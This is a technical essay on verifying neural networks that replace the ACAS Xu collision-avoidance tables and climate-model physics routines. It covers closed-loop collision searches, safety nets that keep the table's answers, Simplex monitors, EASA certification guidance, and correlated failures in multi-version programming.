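The second case is the most worrying, because there would have been no collision without the system. In the fourth case, the switch came just as the intruder's angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

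The safety proof covers only part of the operating range. If the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system never has a near mid-air collision under the proof's assumptions. This proof took 32 minutes. The attempt to prove safety at 950 to 1,000 feet per second failed, which led to the third case in the table.

Random simulation would have missed most of what the backward search found. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at a constant relative altitude, they found an average of 17 collisions. When the relative altitude changed during the encounter, collisions occurred in only about one in every 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations of that kind, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a collision, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

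### Would the original table have collided too?

Bak and Tran don't report running the same test on the table, so their result shows that the networks are unsafe in some encounters, but not that they are less safe than the table they were meant to replace. The network might not be the cause of the first failure. It ordered a turn as soon as it could, and Bak and Tran suggest that the system needs a longer range, so a table with the same range might fail in the same way.

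The test would be easy to adapt to the table, since the search uses only the advisory the system gives in each state, which a program could look up instead of running a network. The table has been hard to access, but the exact diagrams by Boniol and colleagues would be enough, because a test with one intruder and perfect sensors doesn't require the costs. The cleanest comparison would still use the early table that the networks were trained on.

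If the network collides from a starting state where the table avoids a collision, the network has introduced a new danger. If both collide, the network may have copied a fault in the table, and training it to match the table more closely won't help.

The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from Julian and colleagues, who simulated the table and the networks in 10 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. The near mid-air collision rates below are per 10 million encounters. A reversal is a switch from a left turn to a right turn, or vice versa.

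| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| After removing the abrupt penalty from the training data | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| After also allowing for the extra costs added in flight | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The table itself allows some collisions under these harsher conditions. The first set of networks had 25% more collisions than the table. The final set had about the same number as the table, and the difference of 21 could easily be chance. Simulation also exposed a fault that comparing single advisories had missed. After the first correction, plots of the networks' advisories matched the table's well, but the simulated aircraft still reversed direction too often. Looking for the reason led the designers to the extra costs.

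The network sometimes did better than the table when the two disagreed. In one simulated encounter, it gave its first alert seven seconds earlier and avoided a near mid-air collision. In another, it avoided one by turning the other way.

These averages are consistent with Bak and Tran's result, because a network can have fewer collisions than the table overall and still cause some that the table would have avoided.

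### What researchers have proved safe

Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop safety for their two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. Their method divides the possible states into cells and uses a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in each cell. It then calculates which cells the aircraft could be in one second later, and repeats this until either a near mid-air collision becomes possible or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set stops changing first, the system is safe for all future time, as long as the aircraft move as assumed.

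For VerticalCAS, the proof needed 653,600 cells and about five and a half hours of processor time. It held when the aircraft's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, and failed at 6. For HorizontalCAS, the method needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only if both fly at fixed speeds and turn exactly as assumed.

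Both networks disagree with their tables at some grid points, so exact agreement isn't necessary for safety. The networks' behaviour over time matters more. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the VerticalCAS pilot respond up to three seconds late, collisions became possible because the network kept reversing its advice. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, and the network then advises a climb. Each advisory makes sense for the state at the time. A simple rule against repeated reversals restored the guarantee.

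HorizontalCAS had less room for error, and its safety proof failed if turns were even slightly inexact. Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts, calculated a new table and trained new networks on it. The new networks alerted more often and stayed safe when turn rates were off by up to 0.2 degrees per second. This repair changed the reference system itself, so matching the old table more closely would not have achieved it.

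Attempts to prove HorizontalCAS safe failed with position errors of 5%, and with two aircraft of equal speed. These failures don't show that a collision can happen, because the method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, and so counts some paths that no aircraft could fly. Bak and Tran's backward search gives firmer evidence of danger because they replay each collision in the original system.

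In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues reached a more favourable result for some of the same networks that Bak and Tran tested. They proved that the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude are safe in ten scenarios, such as a head-on approach or one aircraft overtaking the other. In each scenario, the own aircraft could start anywhere in an area 10,000 feet by 400 feet. The verification tools nnenum and NNV both succeeded in all ten, with nnenum taking an average of 172 seconds per scenario and NNV 39 hours.

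The two studies are compatible, because ten scenarios cover very little of the operating range. In the first two collisions above, the intruder flies faster than 1,000 feet per second and the own aircraft slower than 150, and none of the ten scenarios has that combination. The system in these scenarios also gives an advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also ran 1,000 random simulations of each scenario in both tools, using the same networks. When the intruder approached from directly behind, the aircraft's sideways position differed between the tools by an average of 243 feet. The researchers suggest that small differences in calculation accumulated over time. If closed-loop simulations of the same networks can diverge this much, a replacement that differs slightly from its reference system can too. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*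 (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) has since proposed standard closed-loop tests for these networks.

Single-input checks can be enough if engineers choose the right property to check. Suppose they first prove that certain actions in each state always lead to another state from which the aircraft can still avoid a collision. If the network picks one of those actions in every such state, the aircraft stays safe indefinitely. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this kind of approach, which avoids analyzing the network and the aircraft's motion together. It checks whether an action is safe, so a network can pass without agreeing with any table.

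### Behaviour between grid points

The table for HorizontalCAS has 32 distances between 0 and 50,000 feet, so neighbouring values are about 1,600 feet apart on average. The two aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so they can spend four seconds or longer between two of these distances. Their path then depends on what the system does between the table's values.

A common alternative to ACAS Xu's nearest-point lookup is interpolation, which blends the costs of the surrounding points. The two methods can give different advisories from the same table. Here is an example with invented costs:

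| Distance | Cost of a turn | Cost of "clear of conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 feet | 4 | 12 |
| 11,000 feet | 10 | 8 |

With nearest-point lookup, the advisory changes from a turn to "clear of conflict" at 10,500 feet. With interpolation, it changes at 10,800 feet, where the blended costs are equal. For an intruder at 10,600 feet, one method therefore advises a turn and the other gives "clear of conflict." A network trained on the table might switch at 10,650 feet, switch at 10,950 feet, or switch back and forth. A network with any of these three behaviors would score 100% in a test at the two grid points.

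Interpolation isn't always the safer choice. Suppose a left turn costs 0 at one grid point and 10 at the next, a right turn costs 10 at the first and 0 at the second, and "clear of conflict" costs 4 at both. Halfway between them, each turn has an interpolated cost of 5, so the system advises "clear of conflict", although a turn is best at both grid points.

The table has no entries for states between its points, so engineers who require agreement with it also have to specify how to read it there. Julian and colleagues believe their network sometimes did better than the table because the network smooths between the points. They may be right, but with no entries to compare against, only a closed-loop test can show it.

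### Physics routines in weather and climate models

The same problem arises when a network replaces part of a weather or climate model. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes, often many kilometres wide. Clouds and other small-scale processes are too fine for this grid to capture, so separate routines estimate their effects on each box. Some of these routines are slow, so researchers have trained networks to imitate them.

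Climate modelers can test a replacement network "offline" by giving it recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with the original routine's. But once the network is part of the climate model, its outputs change the temperature and humidity it receives at the next step. Some networks that do well offline slowly push the simulated climate away from a realistic state, and others produce impossible values and crash the model.

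A small error can build up into a large one. Suppose a network warms the air by 0.001°C too much at every half-hour step. If nothing removed the extra heat, the air would be 17.5°C too warm after the 17,520 steps in a year. If the rest of the model removes 1% of the excess at each step, the error levels off at about 0.1°C. If warmer air instead makes the network add more heat, the error grows faster and faster. An offline test would show the same initial error of 0.001°C in all three cases.

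Training the network over several steps in a row can help, because the loss then includes the effects of the network's earlier errors. Engineers can also keep the original routine as a fallback.

### Limiting how far two systems can drift apart

*Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) turns this reasoning into a guarantee by comparing two networks that control the same physical system from the same starting state. Epsilon-equivalence isn't enough because it only bounds the difference between the networks' outputs on identical inputs. After the first step, the two systems are in slightly different states, so the networks receive different inputs.

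Habeeb and colleagues therefore require the outputs to stay close when the inputs are merely close. Two controllers $K_1$ and $K_2$ are *(L, ε)-conformant* if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\lVert K_1(x_1)-K_2(x_2)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert+\varepsilon,$$

where the double bars measure the size of a difference. The number $L$ limits how strongly the controllers react to a difference in their inputs, and $\varepsilon$ covers the disagreement that remains when the inputs are the same.

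They then assume that the physical system is linear: its next state is $Ax+Bu$, where $x$ is the current state and $u$ is the controller's output. If $\Delta_k$ is the distance between the two systems after $k$ steps, then

$$\Delta_k\le h\,\Delta_{k-1}+c,\qquad h=\lVert A\rVert+\lVert B\rVert L,\qquad c=\lVert B\rVert\,\varepsilon.$$

Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most $h$ and adds at most $c$. Since the gap starts at zero,

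$$\Delta_k\le c\,\frac{1-h^k}{1-h}\quad\text{if } h\ne1,\qquad \Delta_k\le ck\quad\text{if } h=1.$$

The limit depends strongly on $h$. With $c=0.1$, the limit after 100 steps is about 1 if $h=0.9$, exactly 10 if $h=1$, and about 13,800 if $h=1.1$.

Engineers can reuse an old safety proof if there is a small limit on how far the vehicle's path under the new controller can differ from its path under the old one. Suppose they have proved that the old controller keeps the vehicle at least 10 metres from any obstacle for 100 steps. If the vehicle's position under the new controller is never more than 1 metre from its position under the old one at the same step, the new controller keeps it at least 9 metres away for those 100 steps.

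To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues join the two networks into one that outputs the sizes of the input and output differences, so that existing verification tools can compare these sizes. In tests on a simulated rocket landing, the systems always stayed closer together than the guaranteed distance. The guarantee was much too pessimistic when $h$ was above 1, which makes it less useful for reusing proofs.

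The method works for a rocket's thrust, which can change gradually, but it is less suited to ACAS Xu, whose advisories change abruptly. Where a strong left turn borders a strong right turn, two almost identical states can produce turn rates 6 degrees per second apart. The definition then requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 6, even when comparing the system with an exact copy of itself. Two identical systems that start in the same state stay together, but the formula can't show this. Conformance of the costs is easier to establish, but a tiny difference in cost can still change the advisory.

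## Can the old system be kept for the inputs where the new one fails?

If engineers know exactly where the network disagrees with the old system, they can store the old system's answers for those inputs and use the network for everything else. Engineers call the stored answers a *safety net*. This works well when the old system is a finite table, because a computer can find every disagreement before the aircraft flies. When a system has too many possible inputs to check, engineers have to detect likely failures while it runs, and a detector can miss some.

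### How a safety net works

Engineers build the net on the ground and the aircraft consults it in flight:

1. Run the network at every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
2. Wherever the two differ, store the grid point and the table's advisory.
3. In flight, round each measurement to the nearest grid point and look for that point in the store.
4. If the point is there, give the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

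Let $G$ be the set of grid points, $R(x)$ the table's advisory and $N(x)$ the network's. The store covers the set $D$ of grid points where $N(x)\ne R(x)$, and the combined system is

$$S(x)=\begin{cases}R(x)&\text{if }x\in D\\ N(x)&\text{if }x\in G\text{ but }x\notin D.\end{cases}$$

Every point outside $D$ passed the comparison, so $N(x)=R(x)$ there, and $S(x)=R(x)$ on the whole grid.

An aircraft with the safety net gets the same advisory every second as an aircraft that carries the whole table and rounds in the same way. Both therefore fly the same path, and disagreements can't build up over an encounter. Any collision the table would have led to still happens with the safety net.

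A bad network makes the store bigger but can't make an advisory wrong. If the network takes up $M$ bytes and matches the table on a share $c$ of the grid, and each stored entry takes $b$ bytes, the total size is

$$M+b\,(1-c)\,|G|.$$

Even a program that always answers "clear of conflict" would match the table everywhere if the store held every state where the table calls for a turn.

The guarantee requires engineers to run the comparison on the flight computer or an accurate simulation of it, as Jia and Rinard recommend. A different processor could round a sum differently and change the network's choice at a point that isn't in the store.

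### Agreement between grid points

Damour and colleagues introduced safety nets for ACAS Xu in 2021, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their version covers continuous measurements. They divided the space of encounters into boxes with grid points at the corners and checked the network in each one. A box passes if every advisory the network can give there is one that the table also gives somewhere in that box. The safety net stores the table's answers for the boxes that fail.

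In 87% of the boxes, the table has only one advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. The rest lie on the borders between advisories, where more than one advisory is acceptable.

Damour and his co-authors kept the problem small by considering only horizontal encounters with $\tau=0$ and fixing the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. That left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. A fast, approximate tool handled most of them in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours on the rest. If the speeds could vary, there would be about 36.8 billion boxes, which would take more than 600 years to check at the same pace on the same hardware. Damour and his co-authors argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft get similar advisories, but they didn't prove this for the other speeds.

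Christensen and colleagues report that the networks in the two best designs matched the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time and used far more memory than the stored boxes.

### Checking every grid point

Christensen and his co-authors, at the German Aerospace Center, dropped the continuous proof and ran their networks at every grid point. They trained 40 small networks for HorizontalCAS and nine for VerticalCAS, the simplified public systems. They trained each network five times and kept the best result, which took 77 hours for HorizontalCAS and 269 for VerticalCAS.

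Sizes in the table below are in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5% larger than megabytes. The last row, which isn't from the study, gives the size of a plain list of the best advisory at every grid point, using three bits per point for the five horizontal advisories and four bits per point for the nine vertical ones.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
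| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of all advisories | 0.8 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

The vertical store is so large because 2.23% of 36.5 million is more than 800,000 entries, and each takes about 280 bytes. Every further percentage point of errors would add nearly 100 MiB. A few bad networks probably cause most of the vertical system's errors. When Christensen and colleagues compared designs, the vertical networks had a median error ten to a hundred times smaller than the horizontal ones, yet the final vertical networks have an average error about six times larger. They expect choosing a separate design for each network to help the vertical system most.

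For the horizontal networks, they suspect the cause is the jump in angle from −180 to 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran had also blamed for a collision. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump.

On a desktop workstation's processor, a lookup and a network run together average 20 microseconds for the horizontal system and 46 for the vertical one. A flight computer would be slower, but it has a second for each advisory. At the workstation's speed, repeating the whole comparison would take less than a minute for the horizontal grid and about half an hour for the vertical one.

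### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe the result as 100% correct behaviour over the discretized input space, which means the grid points. The system first rounds every other input to the nearest grid point. Far from the intruder, neighbouring distances on the horizontal grid are up to 8,000 feet apart and angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift a distance by up to 4,000 feet and each angle by up to 4.5 degrees. Near the intruder, some distances are only 25 feet apart.

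This rounding may change the specification, depending on how the original system reads its table, and the sources disagree about that. Christensen and colleagues say that the original interpolates between points and that they deliberately departed from it by rounding. Boniol and colleagues say that ACAS Xu itself uses the nearest point. If Boniol and colleagues are right, the safety net gives the same advisory as the table for any single measured state, on or off the grid. If the original interpolates, the safety net and the original can disagree between grid points, and the comparison never tested those states.

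The public systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The horizontal grid ends at 56,000 feet, while the standard requires the real system to track intruders approaching head-on from about 85,000 feet. The horizontal grid also has a single speed for each aircraft, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. The vertical grid stops at climb and descent rates of 6,000 feet per minute, but the design maximum is 10,000. With similar spacing between points, a grid over the full range of horizontal encounters would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in the study. Christensen and his co-authors say the sizes they report shouldn't be used as estimates for a certified product.

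### Does a safety net save memory?

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the four gibibytes that a table for the real system needs. They report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and just over one for the vertical system. But that table covers far more states than the public systems do. Storing the public systems' own costs, at four bytes each, would take about 41 MiB for the horizontal system and 1,250 MiB for the vertical one. The safety nets are smaller than this by factors of roughly 9 and 6, respectively.

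Even that comparison is too favorable to the networks, because they give only the best advisory and discard the costs. A plain list of advisories discards the same information, needs no network, and is just as correct at every grid point. For both systems, the list is also smaller than the safety net.

Storing the entries more compactly would change this for the vertical system. Christensen and his co-authors estimate that a simpler file format would cut its total to about 20 MiB, and they mention that storing grid positions as whole numbers would reduce it further. One network's grid has about 4 million points, so 22 bits can identify a point and four more can record its advisory. At 26 bits per entry, the store would shrink to about 2.5 MiB and the total to 4 MiB, less than a quarter the size of the plain list. For the horizontal system, the networks alone are four times the size of the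 list, so the total would exceed the list however small the store became.

Decision diagrams can compress the real ACAS Xu tables exactly, to about 12 megabytes, so a safety net for those tables also has to compete with them on size. The 2016 network gave a different advisory from the table in about 2% of states. At that rate, a tightly packed safety net for the five audited tables would take about 35 megabytes. To match the diagrams, the networks would have to agree with the tables at roughly 99.4% of points. Boniol and colleagues object more generally that storing pieces of the table offsets part of the compression and complicates the system.

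A safety net would be more useful if it also restored the costs, since the diagrams leave them out. But the network's costs are slightly off almost everywhere, so engineers would have to choose a tolerance and store every state where the error exceeds it. With a strict tolerance, most of the table would have to be stored on the aircraft again.

### Calling the original routine in a weather model

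The aircraft table is too big to carry but quick to read. The physics routines in weather and climate models take up little memory but run slowly, so modellers can keep the whole original routines and call them only when they need them.

The routine's inputs include temperature and humidity at many heights, so nobody can list every combination in advance and mark the ones where the network fails. To address this, Krasnopolsky and colleagues (2008) trained a second network to predict the size of the first network's error from the same inputs. If the predicted error is above a threshold, the model discards the first network's output and runs the original routine.

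This adds little time if the alarms are rare. Suppose the original routine takes 100 times as long as either network. If the model calls it for 2% of inputs, the average time per input is $1+1+0.02\times100=4$ network runs, which is still 25 times faster than always using the original. If the model calls it for 20% of inputs, the average rises to 22 runs, which is less than five times faster.

The original routine's answer is the reference answer by definition, but nothing limits the error when the network replacing it runs instead. Suppose that network makes a large error on 1% of inputs, and a second network, which decides when to use the original routine, catches 95% of those. Large errors then remain on 0.05% of inputs. A climate model with 8,192 columns of air that calls the network every half hour makes about 144 million calls a year, so about 72,000 large errors a year would go uncaught.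 The real number could be higher in a changing climate, because both networks learned from the same kind of data and may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs.

A threshold also ignores small errors that always point the same way, even though they can build up over a long simulation.

### Learned Bloom filters

Another design from computer science, the *Bloom filter*, works more like the safety net. It is a compact record of a set, such as a browser's list of dangerous web addresses. When the browser checks an address, the filter returns either "definitely not on the list" or "probably on the list". It sometimes flags an address that isn't on the list, but it never misses one that is.

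A *learned* Bloom filter puts a trained model in front of an ordinary Bloom filter, which serves as a backup. Engineers run the model on every address on the list of dangerous addresses and store the ones it fails to flag in the backup. The system then treats an address as dangerous if either the model or the backup flags it. Every listed address is flagged, because the backup contains all the ones the model misses.

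The two kinds of false alarm combine. If the model wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe addresses and the backup wrongly flags a share $g$ of the rest, the total is

$$f+(1-f)\,g.$$

If the model and the backup each have a false alarm rate of 0.5% ($f=g=0.5\%$), the combined rate is just under 1%. An ordinary filter with a 1% false alarm rate needs about 9.6 bits per address, or 1.2 megabytes for a million addresses. If the model recognizes half of them, the backup stores only the other 500,000. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it needs about 11 bits for each, or 0.7 megabytes. The learned version therefore saves memory only if the model is smaller than about 0.5 megabytes. As with the safety net, a worse model leaves more for the backup to store but never causes a missed item.

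The filter's guarantee is narrower than the safety net's because it covers only misses. Engineers can list every dangerous address and so rule out misses, but they can't list every safe one, so they can only estimate the false alarm rate. If people start visiting safe addresses that look different from those in the tests, the model may wrongly flag more of them.

### The Simplex architecture

In the *Simplex architecture*, a new controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks the machine's state. If the machine is about to enter a state from which the old, trusted controller might not be able to recover it, the monitor switches to that controller.

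Suppose a car with a network at the controls approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and the trusted controller can always brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=40\text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to hand over while the car is still at least 42 metres away. It must act slightly earlier if the network could speed the car up between two checks.

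The car then stops in time whatever the network does, provided the sensors and brakes work and the calculation is correct. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often the network is wrong or how closely it resembles the old controller. But it covers only safety. If the network drove the car in circles in the middle of an empty car park, the monitor would not intervene.

Simplex also requires the machine to carry a trusted controller that can provably recover from a known set of states. Using the ACAS Xu table as that controller would put much of the table back on the aircraft, and the table has no proven set of recoverable states.

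### A known list or a detector

Engineers have already found every disagreement before flight, so a safety net only has to check whether the current grid point is in the store. The error-predicting network in a climate model instead has to estimate an error that nobody has measured for that input. Engineers can lower the threshold so that it misses fewer errors, but the model then calls the slow routine more often.

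The list applies only to one network and one table. If engineers retrain the network or a standards body revises the table, some entries become unnecessary and some new disagreements are missing, so the list guarantees nothing until engineers repeat the comparison. This takes minutes for the public aircraft systems, so engineers have little reason to skip it.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches for inputs outside the grid. A simple range check detects any speed or distance that the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't supply an advisory, so another part of the aircraft's system has to handle those inputs.

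### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the European Union. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, which lists objectives for anyone applying for approval. Two of the objectives matter most for safety nets.

Objective LM-04 asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model could do in service than it did in development. EASA defines the gap as the difference between a model's error in operation, $E_{\text{out}}$, and its error on the training data, $E_{\text{in}}$. One standard bound on the gap, which holds with probability $1-\delta$, is

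$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how many different patterns that type of model can fit. With $d=100{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta=5\%$, the bound is about 0.55, so a network with no training errors could still be wrong more than half the time. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

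Objective LM-10 is requirements-based verification, which means checking the trained model against each stated requirement. EASA recommends doing this with tests, plus an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement.

Christensen and colleagues argue that an exhaustive comparison satisfies both. If the table is the specification, every entry is a requirement, and the comparison checks them all. Once the store corrects the disagreements, the combined system has no errors at any grid point, so both $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are zero. This is stronger than a statistical bound because it doesn't depend on how often each state comes up in service. A network with a 2% error rate across the grid could have a 10% error rate in real encounters if the states it gets wrong come up more often than others.

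The researchers mapped safety nets to objectives themselves, and they don't report an EASA ruling on the mapping. Their argument is convincing for LM-10 as long as the regulator accepts the table and the rounding rule as the full set of requirements. It is less convincing for some of the other objectives. For example, they say the comparison covers stability because it includes every edge and corner case. But if a small sensor error moves an input to a neighbouring grid point with a different advisory, the safety net's advisory changes too. Proving that both advisories match the table therefore doesn't show that the system is stable.

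Their method also departs from EASA's guidance on data. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test data to share no points with the training data, while Christensen and his co-authors train and test on the same complete table. The rule has little purpose when rounding leaves no inputs outside the table, but an applicant would still have to persuade the regulator of that.

EASA adds two objectives for surrogate models, which approximate a more detailed reference model. Applicants should record the reference model's accuracy, and they should identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. EASA warns that replacing a physics-based model with a machine-learning one may be "another step away from reality". Its examples are engineering simulations, so it isn't clear whether a network that replaces a decision table counts as a surrogate. Christensen and his co-authors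 list neither objective. A safety net removes the extra uncertainty at the grid points, but comparing the network with the table can't measure the table's accuracy.

Damour and his co-authors based their case for certification on the authorities' existing recognition of the table as part of the standard, but they didn't consider agreement with the table enough. They also ran the hybrid system and the real table through simulated encounters and compared the results, because engineers can't trace how a network reaches its answers.

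### Guidance and standards still in draft

EASA is revising the concept paper. It published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may be absent during the operation. EASA (2026) still called the issue "proposed" in a paper for a September conference.

Christensen and colleagues report that the revision keeps LM-10 almost word for word but splits LM-04 into two objectives, one to meet before testing and one to meet afterwards. They say that the exhaustive comparison satisfies the second, but concede that statistical bounds are still too loose to satisfy the first for large networks. They call the split an advantage for safety nets, but an applicant would still fail to comply unless EASA waives the first objective or accepts another kind of evidence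 for it.

Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, which set general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

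The industry standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning is also unfinished. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, and the American body SAE International are preparing it together under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

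## What if the old system is wrong?

A safety net makes the aircraft follow the table at every grid point, even where the table's advisory is a mistake. To find such mistakes, engineers need to state what the system should do without relying on the table. Katz and colleagues did this with ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, and the tables don't satisfy all of them.

### Four properties that fail on the tables

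Katz and his co-authors tested property 5, the strong right turn for a near intruder approaching from the left, on one network. Their solver, Reluplex, took a little over five hours to prove that the property held.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. This failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and his co-authors later judged the failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even if that advisory was a turn and the intruder is now distant.

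Boniol and colleagues checked the properties on their exact diagrams of the five tables and found that four failed (1, 2, 5 and 7). Property 8 is included here for contrast.

| Property | Requirement | Networks (2017) | Tables that fail, by previous advisory (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 (lower is better) | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
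| 2 | For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Proved for 1, failed on 35 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | For a near intruder approaching from the left, turn strongly right | Proved for the 1 tested | Weak right, strong right |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, never turn strongly | Undecided for the 1 tested | Weak left, weak right |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after "weak left", give "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed on the 1 tested | None |

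The researchers looked up the failing states in the original tables and found the same violations there, so the compression didn't cause them. They conclude that several properties proved for the networks don't hold for the tables.

That contrast is weaker than it sounds. Reluplex never proved property 7, and property 2 had already failed on nearly every network. Katz and his co-authors tested property 5 only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and the table satisfies it for that advisory too. Property 1 is the only one that Reluplex proved for most of the networks and that then failed on the tables.

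Property 1 limits a score, but the diagrams store only the final advisory, so Boniol and colleagues had to restate it. They don't explain how. Properties 1 and 2 apply to the same encounters and failed on the same three tables, as they would if both had been restated as "the table advises clear of conflict". That would be a stricter requirement. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 1,000, a weak left turn scores 900 and the other turns score more. Both original properties hold, but the table advises the weak left turn because it has the lowest score. Checking the scores stored for the failing states would show whether the tables break the original properties or only a stricter version.

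### Is the table at fault, or the property?

Boniol and colleagues ask whether the ground truth should be the tables or the written operational requirements. The answer can differ between properties.

Properties 1 and 2 may be too broad, at least if restated in the stricter form, because they limit distance and speed but not direction. For example, a barely moving intruder could be 55,948 feet directly ahead of an aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second. The aircraft would reach it in about 49 seconds, so an early turn could be sensible.

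Property 5 fails only on the tables for an aircraft that is already turning right, which may no longer need a strong turn.

Property 7 gives more reason to suspect the table. A strong turn seems unnecessary when the aircraft won't lose vertical separation for a long time. The property also fails only after weak turns, whereas a preference for repeating the last advisory should make it fail after strong ones.

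Engineers could settle such cases by simulating each failing encounter twice, once following the table and once following the property. They should narrow the property if obeying it causes more collisions or needless turns, and correct the table if the table does worse. The table's own scores can't show which is right, because they come from the model in doubt.

There is little doubt that the network was wrong in the case of property 8, because it violated the property and its output also differed from its table. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it.

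### Errors that both systems share

Comparing a network with its table can't reveal a mistake they have in common, because their outputs match. It can only limit how far apart their error rates are. If the old system is wrong on a share $e_R$ of inputs and the two systems disagree on a share $d$, the replacement's error rate $e_N$ satisfies

$$e_R-d\;\le\;e_N\;\le\;e_R+d.$$

The upper limit holds because the replacement can be wrong only where the old system is also wrong or where the two disagree. The same argument with the two systems swapped gives the lower limit. If the old system is wrong on 5% of inputs ($e_R=5\%$) and the two disagree on 1% ($d=1\%$), the replacement is wrong on 4–6%. If they agreed on every input, the replacement would be wrong on exactly 5%.

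A replacement trained on the old system's outputs is likely to share its errors, because it learns to copy them. In the same example, the replacement must give the same wrong answer as the old system on at least 4% of inputs. Two systems that each erred independently on 5% of inputs would both be wrong on only 0.25%.

Even separately written programs share errors. In the 1980s, some engineers argued that they could test critical software by writing two versions and assuming that the output was correct whenever both agreed. This works only if the versions rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

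Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

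About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification for these faults.

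*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Among 48 accepted programs, two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs had computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle is much larger when the points are almost in a line.

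Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

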